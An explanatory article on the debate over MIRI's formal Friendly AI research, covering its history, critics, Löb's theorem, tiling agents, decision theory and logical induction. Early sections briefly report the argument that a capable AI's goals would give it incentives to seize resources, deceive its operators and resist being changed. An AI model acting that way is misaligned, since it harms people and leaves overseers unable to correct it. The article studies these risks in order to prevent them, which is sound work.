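# Is the expected value of formal Friendly AI research low?

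## What the dispute is about

Formal Friendly AI research is mathematical work on how an artificial intelligence could reason, make decisions and design its own successors while keeping the goals its builders intended. Most of it came from one small non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute in 2000 and became its best-known researcher, uses "Friendly AI" to mean an AI far more capable than humans whose goals are, and remain, good for humanity.

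Since 2012 donors and researchers have argued about whether formal Friendly AI research is worth the money and talent it takes. The main critics mostly agreed with MIRI that advanced AI could do enormous harm, but they doubted that theorems about idealised agents would do much to prevent it, or as much as other uses of the same resources.

### Why a self-improving AI looked dangerous

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave one of the clearest short statements of the fear in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He summarised the institute's reasoning before criticising it. According to his summary, someone may build an AI vastly more intelligent than humans within 20 to 100 years. The AI will probably have a utility function, a rule that scores every possible state of the world, and will act to raise the score. Humans will be unable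 to stop it. The things humans value are a tiny subset of the things a utility function could reward, so unless someone designs the function with great care, it will almost certainly reward something else.

An AI could harm people without malice. The standard example, from a list printed by Econlib (2016), is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which could use the atoms in human bodies to make them. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the general point that nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources, so most goals would give a very capable system an incentive to take resources that people are using. The same goals would give it an incentive to deceive its operators and to resist any attempt to change it.

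Self-improvement adds a further worry. A system that can rewrite its own code may do so many times, and a bad rewrite could damage the code that represents its goals. Every later version would inherit the damage. In a strategy conversation whose transcript MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky called each self-modification "a potentially critical failure". He also doubted that good behaviour in tests would carry over to a superintelligent system, whose circumstances would differ from anything in the tests.

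### Why they turned to mathematics

Suppose a self-modifying AI has a one in a million chance of corrupting its goals each time it rewrites itself, independently of its other rewrites. After a million rewrites, the chance that this has happened at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63 per cent. Because small risks add up in this way, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the announcement of a draft paper, held that statistical testing is the wrong tool for changes that could be catastrophic. The conclusion of a mathematical proof is true if its axioms are, so a long chain of proofs does not add a new independent risk at each step. They concluded that "something like" mathematical reasoning might suit some kinds of self-modification, at some stages of an AI's development.

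That is a more modest claim than critics sometimes took it to be. The same announcement describes the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", and defends it by comparison with chess. A recipe for perfect play on a computer of unlimited power is very different from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion. The argument is that anyone who cannot write down even that recipe is confused about what playing chess involves and has no hope of building the practical machine. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff admitted that they could not be certain the same holds for self-modifying AI, and much of the later argument is about whether it does. In 2016 MIRI similarly granted that practical advanced systems would almost certainly not be logic-based, but argued that a theory of reasoning would still make it easier to design systems people could understand.

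Soares and Fallenstein had another reason for distrusting tests, and it came from a real experiment. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an automated search that had the task of designing an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search found a solution that used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced this. If a crude search can exploit what its designers left out, a system more capable than its designers could do so in ways they would not imagine. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted a precise statement of the problem the system is supposed to solve, and a precise account of why the system should be expected to solve it. The account has to wait until there is a system. The statement, they thought, could begin at once,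 and they divided the work into four areas:

- Decision theory studies how an idealised agent should choose between actions.
- Logical uncertainty concerns facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not yet computed, such as a distant digit of pi.
- Reasoning about successors, which the agenda calls Vingean reflection, asks how an agent can have justified trust in another agent more intelligent than itself.
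- Realistic world-models are accounts of how an agent can learn about, and act on, a world of which it is itself a physical part.

Soares and Fallenstein grouped these under the heading "highly reliable agent designs", often shortened to HRAD. "Agent foundations" is another name for nearly the same work. The agenda also covered how to make an AI tolerate its programmers' mistakes and how it could learn what to value. Those topics had more support among outside AI researchers, and the dispute is mostly about HRAD.

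### How the argument unfolded

MIRI began with almost the opposite aim, which was to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. Yudkowsky and his co-founders, Brian and Sabine Atkins, assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky abandoned that assumption, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem. Between about 2006 and 2012 it spent most of its effort building communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Many of them met on LessWrong, a discussion website where much of the dispute took place.

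Karnofsky posted his critique on LessWrong in 2012 to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. He thought that even a carefully checked Friendly design would probably fail, and he quoted Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography and decision theory, on how often security proofs contain an error or rest on a faulty definition of security. He also thought the institute had neglected the possibility of "tool" AI, which would display recommendations, as a map service displays routes, and leave people to act on them. After reading a draft, Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, replied that the complaints were either correct, or incorrect but never clearly addressed in the institute's writing.

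The institute took its present name in 2013 and made technical research its main work. In the transcript from MIRI, Muehlhauser says he changed his mind at the beginning of that year, partly because he thought nobody else would make the technical progress. He also thought that trying to design a Friendly system might teach people things about strategy that they would not learn from abstract thought alone. His other reasons were that hard mathematics attracted very able people and made a better impression on universities, and that other organisations were by then doing the community work. Only part of this case depends on the theorems being useful for building anything. Yudkowsky's reason was that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so someone had to.

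Paul Christiano, later the leading advocate of training AI to reason in ways that people approve of, helped refine the tiling results at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. When the draft appeared in June 2013, Jonah Sinick, a LessWrong contributor who wrote about effective philanthropy, questioned in the comments whether its model of self-modification was especially relevant. Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, took part in the strategy conversation, which also included Karnofsky and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Steinhardt was not convinced that safety has to be built in from the start. He expected that more technical safety work would let people add it later in a system's development.

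The agenda by Soares and Fallenstein followed in 2014. Two years later the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell, gave MIRI a grant while expressing strong reservations about its research. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a longer assessment of the mathematical part of that research in 2017. That year MIRI moved its main effort to a new programme that involved more engineering, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had lost hope in that programme too.

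MIRI turned to policy in 2023 and announced the change in its 2024 strategy update. Stewart (2024) wrote in *April 2024 Newsletter* that public communication and policy change were the new top priority because MIRI had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development. By then, Soares had moved from chief executive to president. MIRI was still supporting some technical research that spring, but MIRI (2024) reported in June that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. MIRI's plans for 2026 include helping others who warn the public about superintelligence and working out how the world could stop its development (MIRI, 2025). In 2026 it has also been running a channel for AI news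 and analysis.

The organisation at the centre of the dispute no longer treats this mathematics as its main work. Its stated reason was lack of time, so it may still think this is the right research to do but expect it to come too late.

### Expected value, marginal value and opportunity cost

Muehlhauser made the case for funding in terms of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources available. Sinick and Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked for the institute, commented on a draft of his post, MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), and the philosopher Nick Beckstead suggested how to lay out the argument. The post argues that, to a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters, and that this future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else. It concludes that there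 is a strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop better. Its last premise is that Friendly AI research is the most promising such project. Muehlhauser thought this premise the most dubious and the least explored, and most of the critics attacked it.

The premise makes a comparison that three terms from economics and decision theory help clarify. The *expected value* of an action is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. By this measure, a small chance of a large benefit can be worth pursuing, and people act on that idea in ordinary life. *A Response to Matthews on AI Risk* gives the example of a volunteer in a US presidential campaign, whose chance of changing the result is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. *Marginal value* is the value of the next unit of money or effort, given what people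 are already putting in. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best alternative use of that money or effort.

Here is an invented example. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people.

| Use of one million dollars | Reduction in the chance of catastrophe | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| First million for the mathematics | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Second million for the mathematics | 1 in 50,000 | 20,000 |
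| One million for the best alternative | 1 in 20,000 | 50,000 |

The first million dollars should go to the mathematics, but the second should go to the alternative, where it would save 50,000 lives instead of 20,000. The average can mislead here, because spending both million on the mathematics would save 60,000 lives per million, which looks better than the alternative.

Defenders of MIRI have argued that its work has high marginal value because so few people were doing it. One participant in the LessWrong thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* compared a popular cause to a rope that many people are already pulling, where one more person makes little difference, and added that "this is not a well-tugged rope". Soares and Fallenstein likewise restricted their agenda to problems that did not already have many people working on them. The answer in the thread was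 that progress counts only so far as it raises the chance of final success, which work on a neglected problem may not do.

Karnofsky rejected the argument that the stakes are so large that even an infinitesimal chance of being right would justify donations, and he noted that the institute's leading figures seemed to reject it too. The case for the research therefore requires a non-negligible probability that it helps.

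### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The expected value is low" can mean that the research is worthless, so that even its first million dollars would save no lives. It can mean that the research has some value but does less good than the alternatives from the first dollar on, as it would in the example if the first million saved 40,000 lives. Or it can mean that the research deserves some funding but should not get more, as in the example with the figures in the table. These claims need different evidence. One clear case of the mathematics helping to make a real system safer would show that the research is not worthless, but would be very little help in deciding whether to fund a second team.

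Sinick's position in 2013 was that other activities would reduce the risk from AI more cost-effectively than formal Friendly AI research. In the discussion under the announcement by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, he wrote that he would bet very heavily on this, and named making people more rational, spreading concern for global welfare, and building up the skills of those who share that concern. Some of his reasons, if sound, would mean that the research had a value close to nothing. But he kept comparing it with the alternatives, and told Yudkowsky that anyone defending the research as the best use of charity would have to show that it was better than the alternatives.

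Dewey came close to the third claim in 2017. He thought the mathematical work was unlikely to help much and that other lines of research were more promising. But he also thought hardly anyone else would fund the mathematical work, so he was keen for some of it to continue. He thought MIRI was about the right size at the time and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

Karnofsky's view in 2012 does not fit neatly under any of the three. He suspected that the institute's arguments would increase the danger if people accepted them, because they encouraged work on AI that acts by itself rather than AI that only advises. If so, the value of the work would be negative. But he did not say that the institute should get no money, and he found the case for some funding stronger than the case for as much as it had at the time.

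## What the research has tried to prove

The best-known finding of formal Friendly AI research, published by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in 2013, is that an AI built in the most straightforward way to act only on proofs of safety cannot approve a successor that works as it does. Much of the later mathematics is an attempt to overcome this obstacle. The rest mostly concerns decision theory and logical uncertainty.

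### Löb's theorem

In logic, a theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode proofs, so a theory of arithmetic can contain statements about what it proves. For any statement φ, such a theory T has a statement □φ, which means "T proves φ".

Anyone who trusts T will accept that if T proves φ, then φ is true. In symbols, this is □φ → φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ, so a consistent T cannot prove every statement of the form □φ → φ.

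A theory can therefore prove that its own proofs of φ are reliable (□φ → φ) only when it can prove φ anyway. A consistent theory cannot prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 either. A theory that proved □φ → φ for every φ would also prove 0 = 1, which would make it useless.

The proof is short. It uses a method of Kurt Gödel's to construct a statement S that amounts to "if T proves S, then φ".

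1. If T proves S, then T also proves □S, because T can check its own proofs. Since S amounts to □S → φ, T then proves φ.
2. T can follow the reasoning of step 1 itself, so T proves □S → □φ.
3. The theorem assumes that T proves □φ → φ. Combined with step 2, this gives a proof in T of □S → φ.
4. But □S → φ is what S amounts to, so T proves S. By step 1, T proves φ.

### Why an agent cannot approve its successor

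Suppose an AI runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only when T proves that opening it is safe. Its designers offer it a replacement that thinks faster and will find proofs the present AI never would, but that uses the same theory and follows the same rule. Handing over control is itself an action, so the AI needs a proof that the handover is safe.

The AI can easily prove that the replacement will open a valve only if T proves that doing so is safe. It then has to get from "T proves that opening this valve is safe" to "opening this valve is safe" for every valve that the replacement might open. This step again has the form □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, T proves it only for the valves that T can already prove safe to open. So if T is consistent, the AI has no general proof that the replacement is safe.

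To prove each of the replacement's future decisions safe, the AI would have to do all the replacement's thinking in advance, which would make the replacement useless. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted an agent to be able to trust a successor whose particular decisions it cannot predict. They called this requirement the Vingean principle, after Vernor Vinge, a novelist who argued that people cannot foresee what a much smarter mind would do. An agent that approves successors that share its goals and way of deciding is called a *tiling* agent, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

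The problem can arise even if an AI never rewrites its code. One participant in the discussion under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* said that what matters is whether an agent can reason about how it will decide later. A sophisticated agent should look for information because it expects the information to improve its decisions. This seems more robust than having its designers build in a desire for information for its own sake.

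*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) extends the difficulty to agents that philosophers and game theorists describe in terms of knowledge and belief instead of proof. The derivation of Löb's theorem needs only three properties of □. If T proves φ, then it proves □φ. T also proves that if it proves both φ and "φ implies ψ", then it proves ψ, and that if it proves φ, then it proves □φ. In the standard logics of knowledge and belief, "the agent knows" and "the agent believes" have the same three properties. Logics of knowledge add that whatever an agent knows is true, and logics of belief commonly add that an agent never believes a contradiction. Either addition makes the logic inconsistent once the agent can form statements about itself. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the contradiction and keep a defensible picture of human-like knowledge and belief.

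### Partial escapes

One remedy is to give each successor a weaker theory, but this works for only a limited number of generations. Let T₁ be Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, which can approve one that uses T₈. After ten handovers, the agent in charge has only Peano arithmetic and cannot approve another agent that uses it. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ only postpones this. Each generation also assumes less than the one before, although the purpose of building successors was to get more capable agents.

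Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft paper describes ways to extend trust indefinitely from one theory to the next. One uses an infinite sequence of theories, each of which can prove the next one sound. Theory number *n* assumes that the next theory is sound if the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in standard set theory. A theory can check this condition for any single number, which lets it prove the next theory sound, but it cannot prove the condition for all numbers at once. The theories still get weaker along the sequence, but none is too weak to prove the next one sound.

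Another way around the problem is to let every generation use the same theory, which contains an unspecified number κ. Roughly, when a successor proves something about κ, its predecessor concludes only that it holds for κ − 1. Because κ never gets a value, the agents never find that it has reached zero. The drawback is that their goals must still work when κ is replaced by κ − 1. For example, if a successor proves that the plant is safe for the next κ steps, its predecessor concludes only that the plant is safe for the next κ − 1.

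Both devices work mathematically, but according to the draft's own abstract, they only partly address the underlying puzzle. People don't decide whether to trust a colleague by calculating with an unspecified number, and it is unclear that an AI should.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests a different remedy, which is to forbid the successor to act. The paper observes that if the successor only looks for proofs, its predecessor has an easier problem, because it only has to accept particular judgements, not affirm in advance every judgement the successor might make. For a single AI, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite. If the successor may act, the problem becomes much harder.

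The draft paper left two larger problems open. The first was the general question of how a probabilistic agent should judge changes to itself. A valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns, so Yudkowsky and Herreshoff could split an agent into a suggester, which proposes actions by any method, and a verifier, which accepts only those with a proof. But new evidence can overturn an argument that an action is *probably* good, so a suggester could mislead the verifier by showing it only the favourable evidence. The paper's extension to probabilities is "very crude", according to the announcement.

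The other problem was limited computing power. A real agent cannot check every possible successor to find the best one, and if it settles for any that is good enough, it may accept one much worse than it could have built. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, had proposed that a program should rewrite itself when it can prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff thought his rule left too much unspecified.

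### Choosing against a copy

The work on decision theory starts from cases in which the usual rules for choosing seem to give bad advice. One is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. With the payoffs that Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, used, the first player gets:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
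|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| First player defects | 3 | 1 |

Suppose two identical programs play once, and each knows the other is identical. Under causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent considers only what its action causes. One program's move does not cause the other's. If the other cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* on average, and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defecting looks better by one point whatever *p* is, so both programs defect and get 1 each. But identical programs must make the same move, so if one had cooperated, both would have, and they would have got 2 each.

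Many decision theorists think that defecting is rational even against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that someone who could reprogram one of the copies just before the game should make it defect. But they argued that someone writing the program that both copies will run should make it cooperate, and that AI designers are in that position.

Cooperating can be the better choice even when the other player is not an exact copy, which answers the common objection that agents seldom meet one. If the other player makes the same move 90 per cent of the time, cooperating brings an average of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points and defecting brings 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, cooperation does better whenever the chance of a match is above 75 per cent. Soares and Fallenstein suggested that an AI could be in this situation with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and could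 predict many of its choices.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the action that would be the best news. This gives the right answer in the copy case but the wrong one in others. In an example from the same paper, an AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. She demands $100 million in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or there is a scandal and it would refuse. The AI knows this. An evidential agent that receives the demand pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal, even though it does nothing to prevent one. Before the researcher acts, an agent that would pay can expect to lose about $100.2 million, and one that would refuse only $0.6 million.

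An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses that demand but gives in to another. In this case, the researcher releases a virus that will cost the AI at least $150 million unless it pays $100 million within a day, and she releases it only if she is quite sure that the AI will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so the causal agent pays. She released the virus because she expected this, and she would not have released it against an agent that refuses to pay.

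### Programs that read each other's code

In another version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two programs can read each other's source code before they move. A program could be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a single extra space in the other's code would make it defect. In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein, Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire and Yudkowsky studied a more robust rule. Their program FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

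Löb's theorem, which prevented an agent from approving its successor, makes two FairBots cooperate even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Let C be the statement that FairBot cooperates with its copy. FairBot cooperates whenever it can prove that its copy will, so T proves □C → C from the code. By Löb's theorem, T proves C. Each program finds that proof and cooperates, and each gets 2 points.

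If FairBot meets a program that always defects, it finds no proof of cooperation and defects, so it gets 1 point instead of 0. It cooperates with other programs that follow its rule, even if their code is different. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which gets it 2 points when it could have defected and gotten 3 without risk. PrudentBot, from the 2014 paper, defects against such programs but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

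FairBot as defined may search for proofs forever. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited memory and speed, and showed that programs that search only for proofs up to a set length can still cooperate if that limit is large enough. This is one of the few cases where a result for ideal agents has a proven counterpart for limited ones. Critch's result still applies only to agents that read each other's code and reason about it by formal proof.

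### Functional decision theory and its missing piece

In 2017 Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory as a general rule for such cases. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The same function may run in the agent, in a copy of the agent, or in the head of someone predicting what the agent will do. Under this theory, the agent should choose the output that would have the best results if the function gave that output everywhere it runs.

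Against an exact copy, the agent therefore compares 2 points for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. It also refuses both of the researcher's demands. In the scandal case, its decision affects whether she sends the demand but not whether there is a scandal. In the virus case, she predicts the refusal and does not release the virus.

It is difficult to say what "if the function gave that output" means. Causal decision theory answers its own version of this question with a precise method that Soares and Fallenstein took from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The method is to draw a diagram of causes and effects, cut the arrows leading into the action, set the action to the one being tested, and follow the arrows out of it. But the output of a mathematical function is not an event with causes. If the function in fact returns "cooperate", the statement that it returns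 "defect" is false in the way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. To evaluate defection, the agent needs a rule for which other mathematical facts to change along with this one and which to leave alone. Researchers call such suppositions logical counterfactuals.

The rule seems clear enough for an exact copy of the agent, but it is unclear for a program that is merely similar or for a predictor who uses rough shortcuts.

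A well-known example shows how badly an agent can go wrong without a good rule. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for proofs of what it would get in each case and acts on the first comparison it proves. Suppose it proves the statement "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing". It then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first part is true. The second part is also true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10, and any "if" statement with a false condition is true. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, T then proves the statement itself. If the agent's search reaches that proof first, the agent takes the $5 instead of the $10.

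### What to believe before the computation finishes

Someone who doesn't know the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi will give it about a 10 per cent chance of being a 7. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of logical uncertainty, because it requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one already knows.

The usual defence of that requirement is that if someone's probabilities break the rules, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that this person will accept and is sure to lose money on. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport point out in *Understanding Trust* (2025) that this argument assumes the bookmaker knows no more than the bettor. A bookmaker who had computed the digit could take money from anyone who had not, and that would not make the bettor irrational.

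In 2016 Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Soares and Jessica Taylor published a weaker standard, logical induction. They imagined a market in shares of mathematical statements. Each share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price each day is the reasoner's current probability for the statement. Meanwhile a theorem prover slowly confirms statements. The traders are all the betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. The prices meet the standard if no trader can exploit the market.

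Much follows from this one condition. Suppose a program can quickly write out an endless list of provable statements with longer and longer proofs. If their prices stayed at 90 cents, a trader could keep buying, limit how much it had at stake at any time, and gain 10 cents whenever the prover confirmed a statement. The condition rules this out, so the prices approach $1, eventually long before the prover reaches the statements. By similar reasoning, prices for distant digits of pi settle near 10 cents if no efficient trader can spot a pattern in them. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. The reasoner also comes to hold accurate beliefs about its own prices, which is useful for anyone trying to prove that an agent can trust itself.

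The 2016 paper gives an algorithm that meets the standard. Each day the algorithm adds more traders from a complete list and gives each a limited budget. It then searches for prices at which their combined trades would make no significant gain, however the unsettled statements turn out. Such prices always exist, but the search takes so long that the algorithm is of no practical use, because the number of true-false combinations it has to consider doubles with each new statement.

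More speed would not fully solve the problem, because most of the guarantees concern the long run and put no useful limit on the wait. Demski and colleagues note that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything.

### A tiling theorem for agents that use probabilities

AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. That removed an objection to tiling agents that use probabilities, but it did not show that such agents would trust themselves. In March 2025, Demski and colleagues sketched some positive results for agents that follow updateless decision theory.

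Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose that a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain an average of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. After seeing the coin land heads, an agent that reasons in the usual way keeps its $10, but an updateless agent pays. Because an updateless agent already acts as it would have committed to act, it should have less reason to modify itself to bind its future choices.

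The simplest of the 2025 theorems is about an agent that fixes its response to every possible situation in one computation. If rewards depend only on outward behaviour, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could do equally well by acting as if it had. Demski and colleagues found this unsatisfying because such an agent does not have to trust its later decisions, and no powerful agent could settle everything in advance.

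The main theorem is about an agent that decides one situation at a time. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, someone might ask it twice to press a red or a green button, wiping its memory of the first choice in between, and pay $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks its other choice is probably red, it presses red. An agent with that weakness would have a reason to change itself, so the theorem's assumptions exclude such cases. Under those assumptions, no self-modifying action has a higher expected value than the best action that leaves the agent unmodified.

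The argument is that an agent gains nothing by modifying itself to force a later choice. Such a modification is worth no more than making the same choice freely, and that choice cannot be better than the best one available. The agent expects its own decision procedure to do as well as that best choice and to fit with what it does now, and it knows that it will use the procedure. It does not need to know what it will choose, which is what the Vingean principle requires.

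Two of the assumptions are very strong. One is that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation and doesn't force further modifications. The other is that the agent values its future choice as accurately as if it already knew it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

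Logical induction might provide a more realistic model of an agent that does not know such things, but it fits badly with updateless decision theory. An updateless agent relies on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's are close to arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had learned from its own thinking unless it has a good reason not to.

They illustrate this with a biased coin that the agent sees tossed several times before the toss that counts. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and should pay if the chance of heads is below 10 in 11. If the predictor averages over every series of tosses that the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them. Nobody has shown how to get the same behaviour from an agent whose evidence consists of its own calculations,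 and it is unclear what counts as an observation in that case.

### What is still unsolved

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant treat tiling as part of the wider problem that a real agent belongs to the world it reasons about. To such an agent, its future self is "just another part of the environment". The best-known mathematical model of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, does not account for this. AIXI has unlimited computing power. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

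*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that no program can approximate AIXI in that way. So if AIXI's world contains another AIXI, the possibilities it considers do not include the truth. Critics have also long objected that AIXI treats itself as outside the world, and so would not understand that dropping an anvil on its hardware would destroy it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) turned complaints of this kind into theorems, mainly about a variant of AIXI that predicts its own actions together with what it observes. These theorems make some progress by showing exactly how a model fails, but they do not provide one that works.

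By 2026 the main open problems were these:

- Trust in a more capable successor. Demski published a second tiling paper, *Communication & Trust*, in 2025, and in *Understanding Trust project update* he calls it an incremental improvement. An unsigned manuscript, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to replace the strongest assumption in the 2025 theorem with errors that average out to zero as the agent learns. It shows no sign of review, so it is a lead at most.
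- Trust between people and AI. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page describing the research he supervises for a training programme, Demski says that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another. One of his projects there models human thought as one logical inductor and AI as another, and asks when the first should trust the second.
- Logical counterfactuals. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that a satisfactory theory of counterfactual reasoning did not exist. The 2025 tiling theorems do without one. They use the expected value of an outcome given that the agent takes an action, which makes sense only while the agent does not yet know what it will do.
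- Learning without giving up commitments. *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a LessWrong topic page that Demski last edited in May 2026, acknowledges that updateless decision theory in some senses does not learn. Proposed repairs let the agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on what it sees.
- Reasoning with limited computation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that extra conditions on logical induction would be enough for a better tiling theorem, but they have not proved it. They expect that even this theorem would be "woefully unrealistic".

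## How the research is supposed to make AI safer

The people who proved these theorems did not expect engineers to use them directly in a working AI. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Fallenstein, who had attended two of MIRI's workshops, whether practical AI would run on logic and proofs. She answered that no realistic AI could prove that its actions would turn out well. She hoped the present results would lead to a series of insights that would eventually help someone build a safe system.

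Defenders of the research have had different ideas about how it could make AI safer, and they have not always said which one they meant. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) sorts the published and informal arguments into four. The research might produce by-products that are useful elsewhere, clear up confusion about what agents are, yield a theory exact enough to build one safe agent from scratch, or yield a theory exact enough to predict how any agent will behave. The last three arguments each come with a much bigger claim, that this is the most important kind of AI safety research and that nobody can make smarter-than-human AI safe without it. The bigger claim also requires that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed.

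### By-products

The argument from by-products requires only that some result improve people's understanding of a topic that matters for safety, and that someone working on another approach find the result useful. Wei Dai has made this kind of argument for decision theory, saying it can help people understand failures caused by flaws in how an AI makes decisions. He did not compare decision theory with other research.

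That makes the argument easy to defend, but it gives a donor little help in choosing which kind of safety research to fund, because other kinds have by-products too. Some by-products may also be harmful. Dai stopped working on decision theory partly because he worried that the work would help people build more capable AI sooner.

### Clearing up confusion

MIRI's researchers rely mostly on what they call deconfusion, which means replacing unclear ideas about a subject with ones clear enough to reason with. Rice and Manheim quote Yudkowsky, Soares, Demski and MIRI's Rob Bensinger saying so. The argument holds only if people are confused about agents in ways that matter for safety, and mathematical work is a good way to reduce that confusion. The research need not end in a finished theory. Demski doubts that there is a true theory of rationality. He works on the subject because he is still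 confused about it, and AI safety seems fairly hopeless to him while he remains confused. Yudkowsky expected that the ideas worth using in a real AI would be simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, and that the complicated parts of the mathematics would not carry over.

Dewey tried in 2017 to write down the case for the research after many conversations with MIRI's staff. The version he found most compelling was roughly this:

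1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many plausible systems once those systems are capable enough.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying description of how an AI should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced AI are likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Designers should therefore start from a satisfying description of reasoning and decision-making.

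Dewey thought this case rested on basic understanding helping with unforeseen problems. He compared it to the case for basic science, which has a very good record of finding important truths nobody could have predicted.

Soares called this a decent summary but corrected it in two places. He did not think an AI's code had to be free of errors. Large programs always contain trivial flaws, and he expected that even a serious flaw would usually stop an AI from working or make it misbehave in ways its developers could easily see. He worried instead about early design choices that look small but later make the system extremely hard to align with its operators' intentions.

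His example was how the programming language C stores text. In the early 1970s its designers chose to mark the end of text with a zero instead of recording its length at the start. A program that copies such text without checking its length can run past the space set aside for it and overwrite whatever is stored next. Attackers have exploited this for decades, and by the time the danger was clear, much software depended on the choice.

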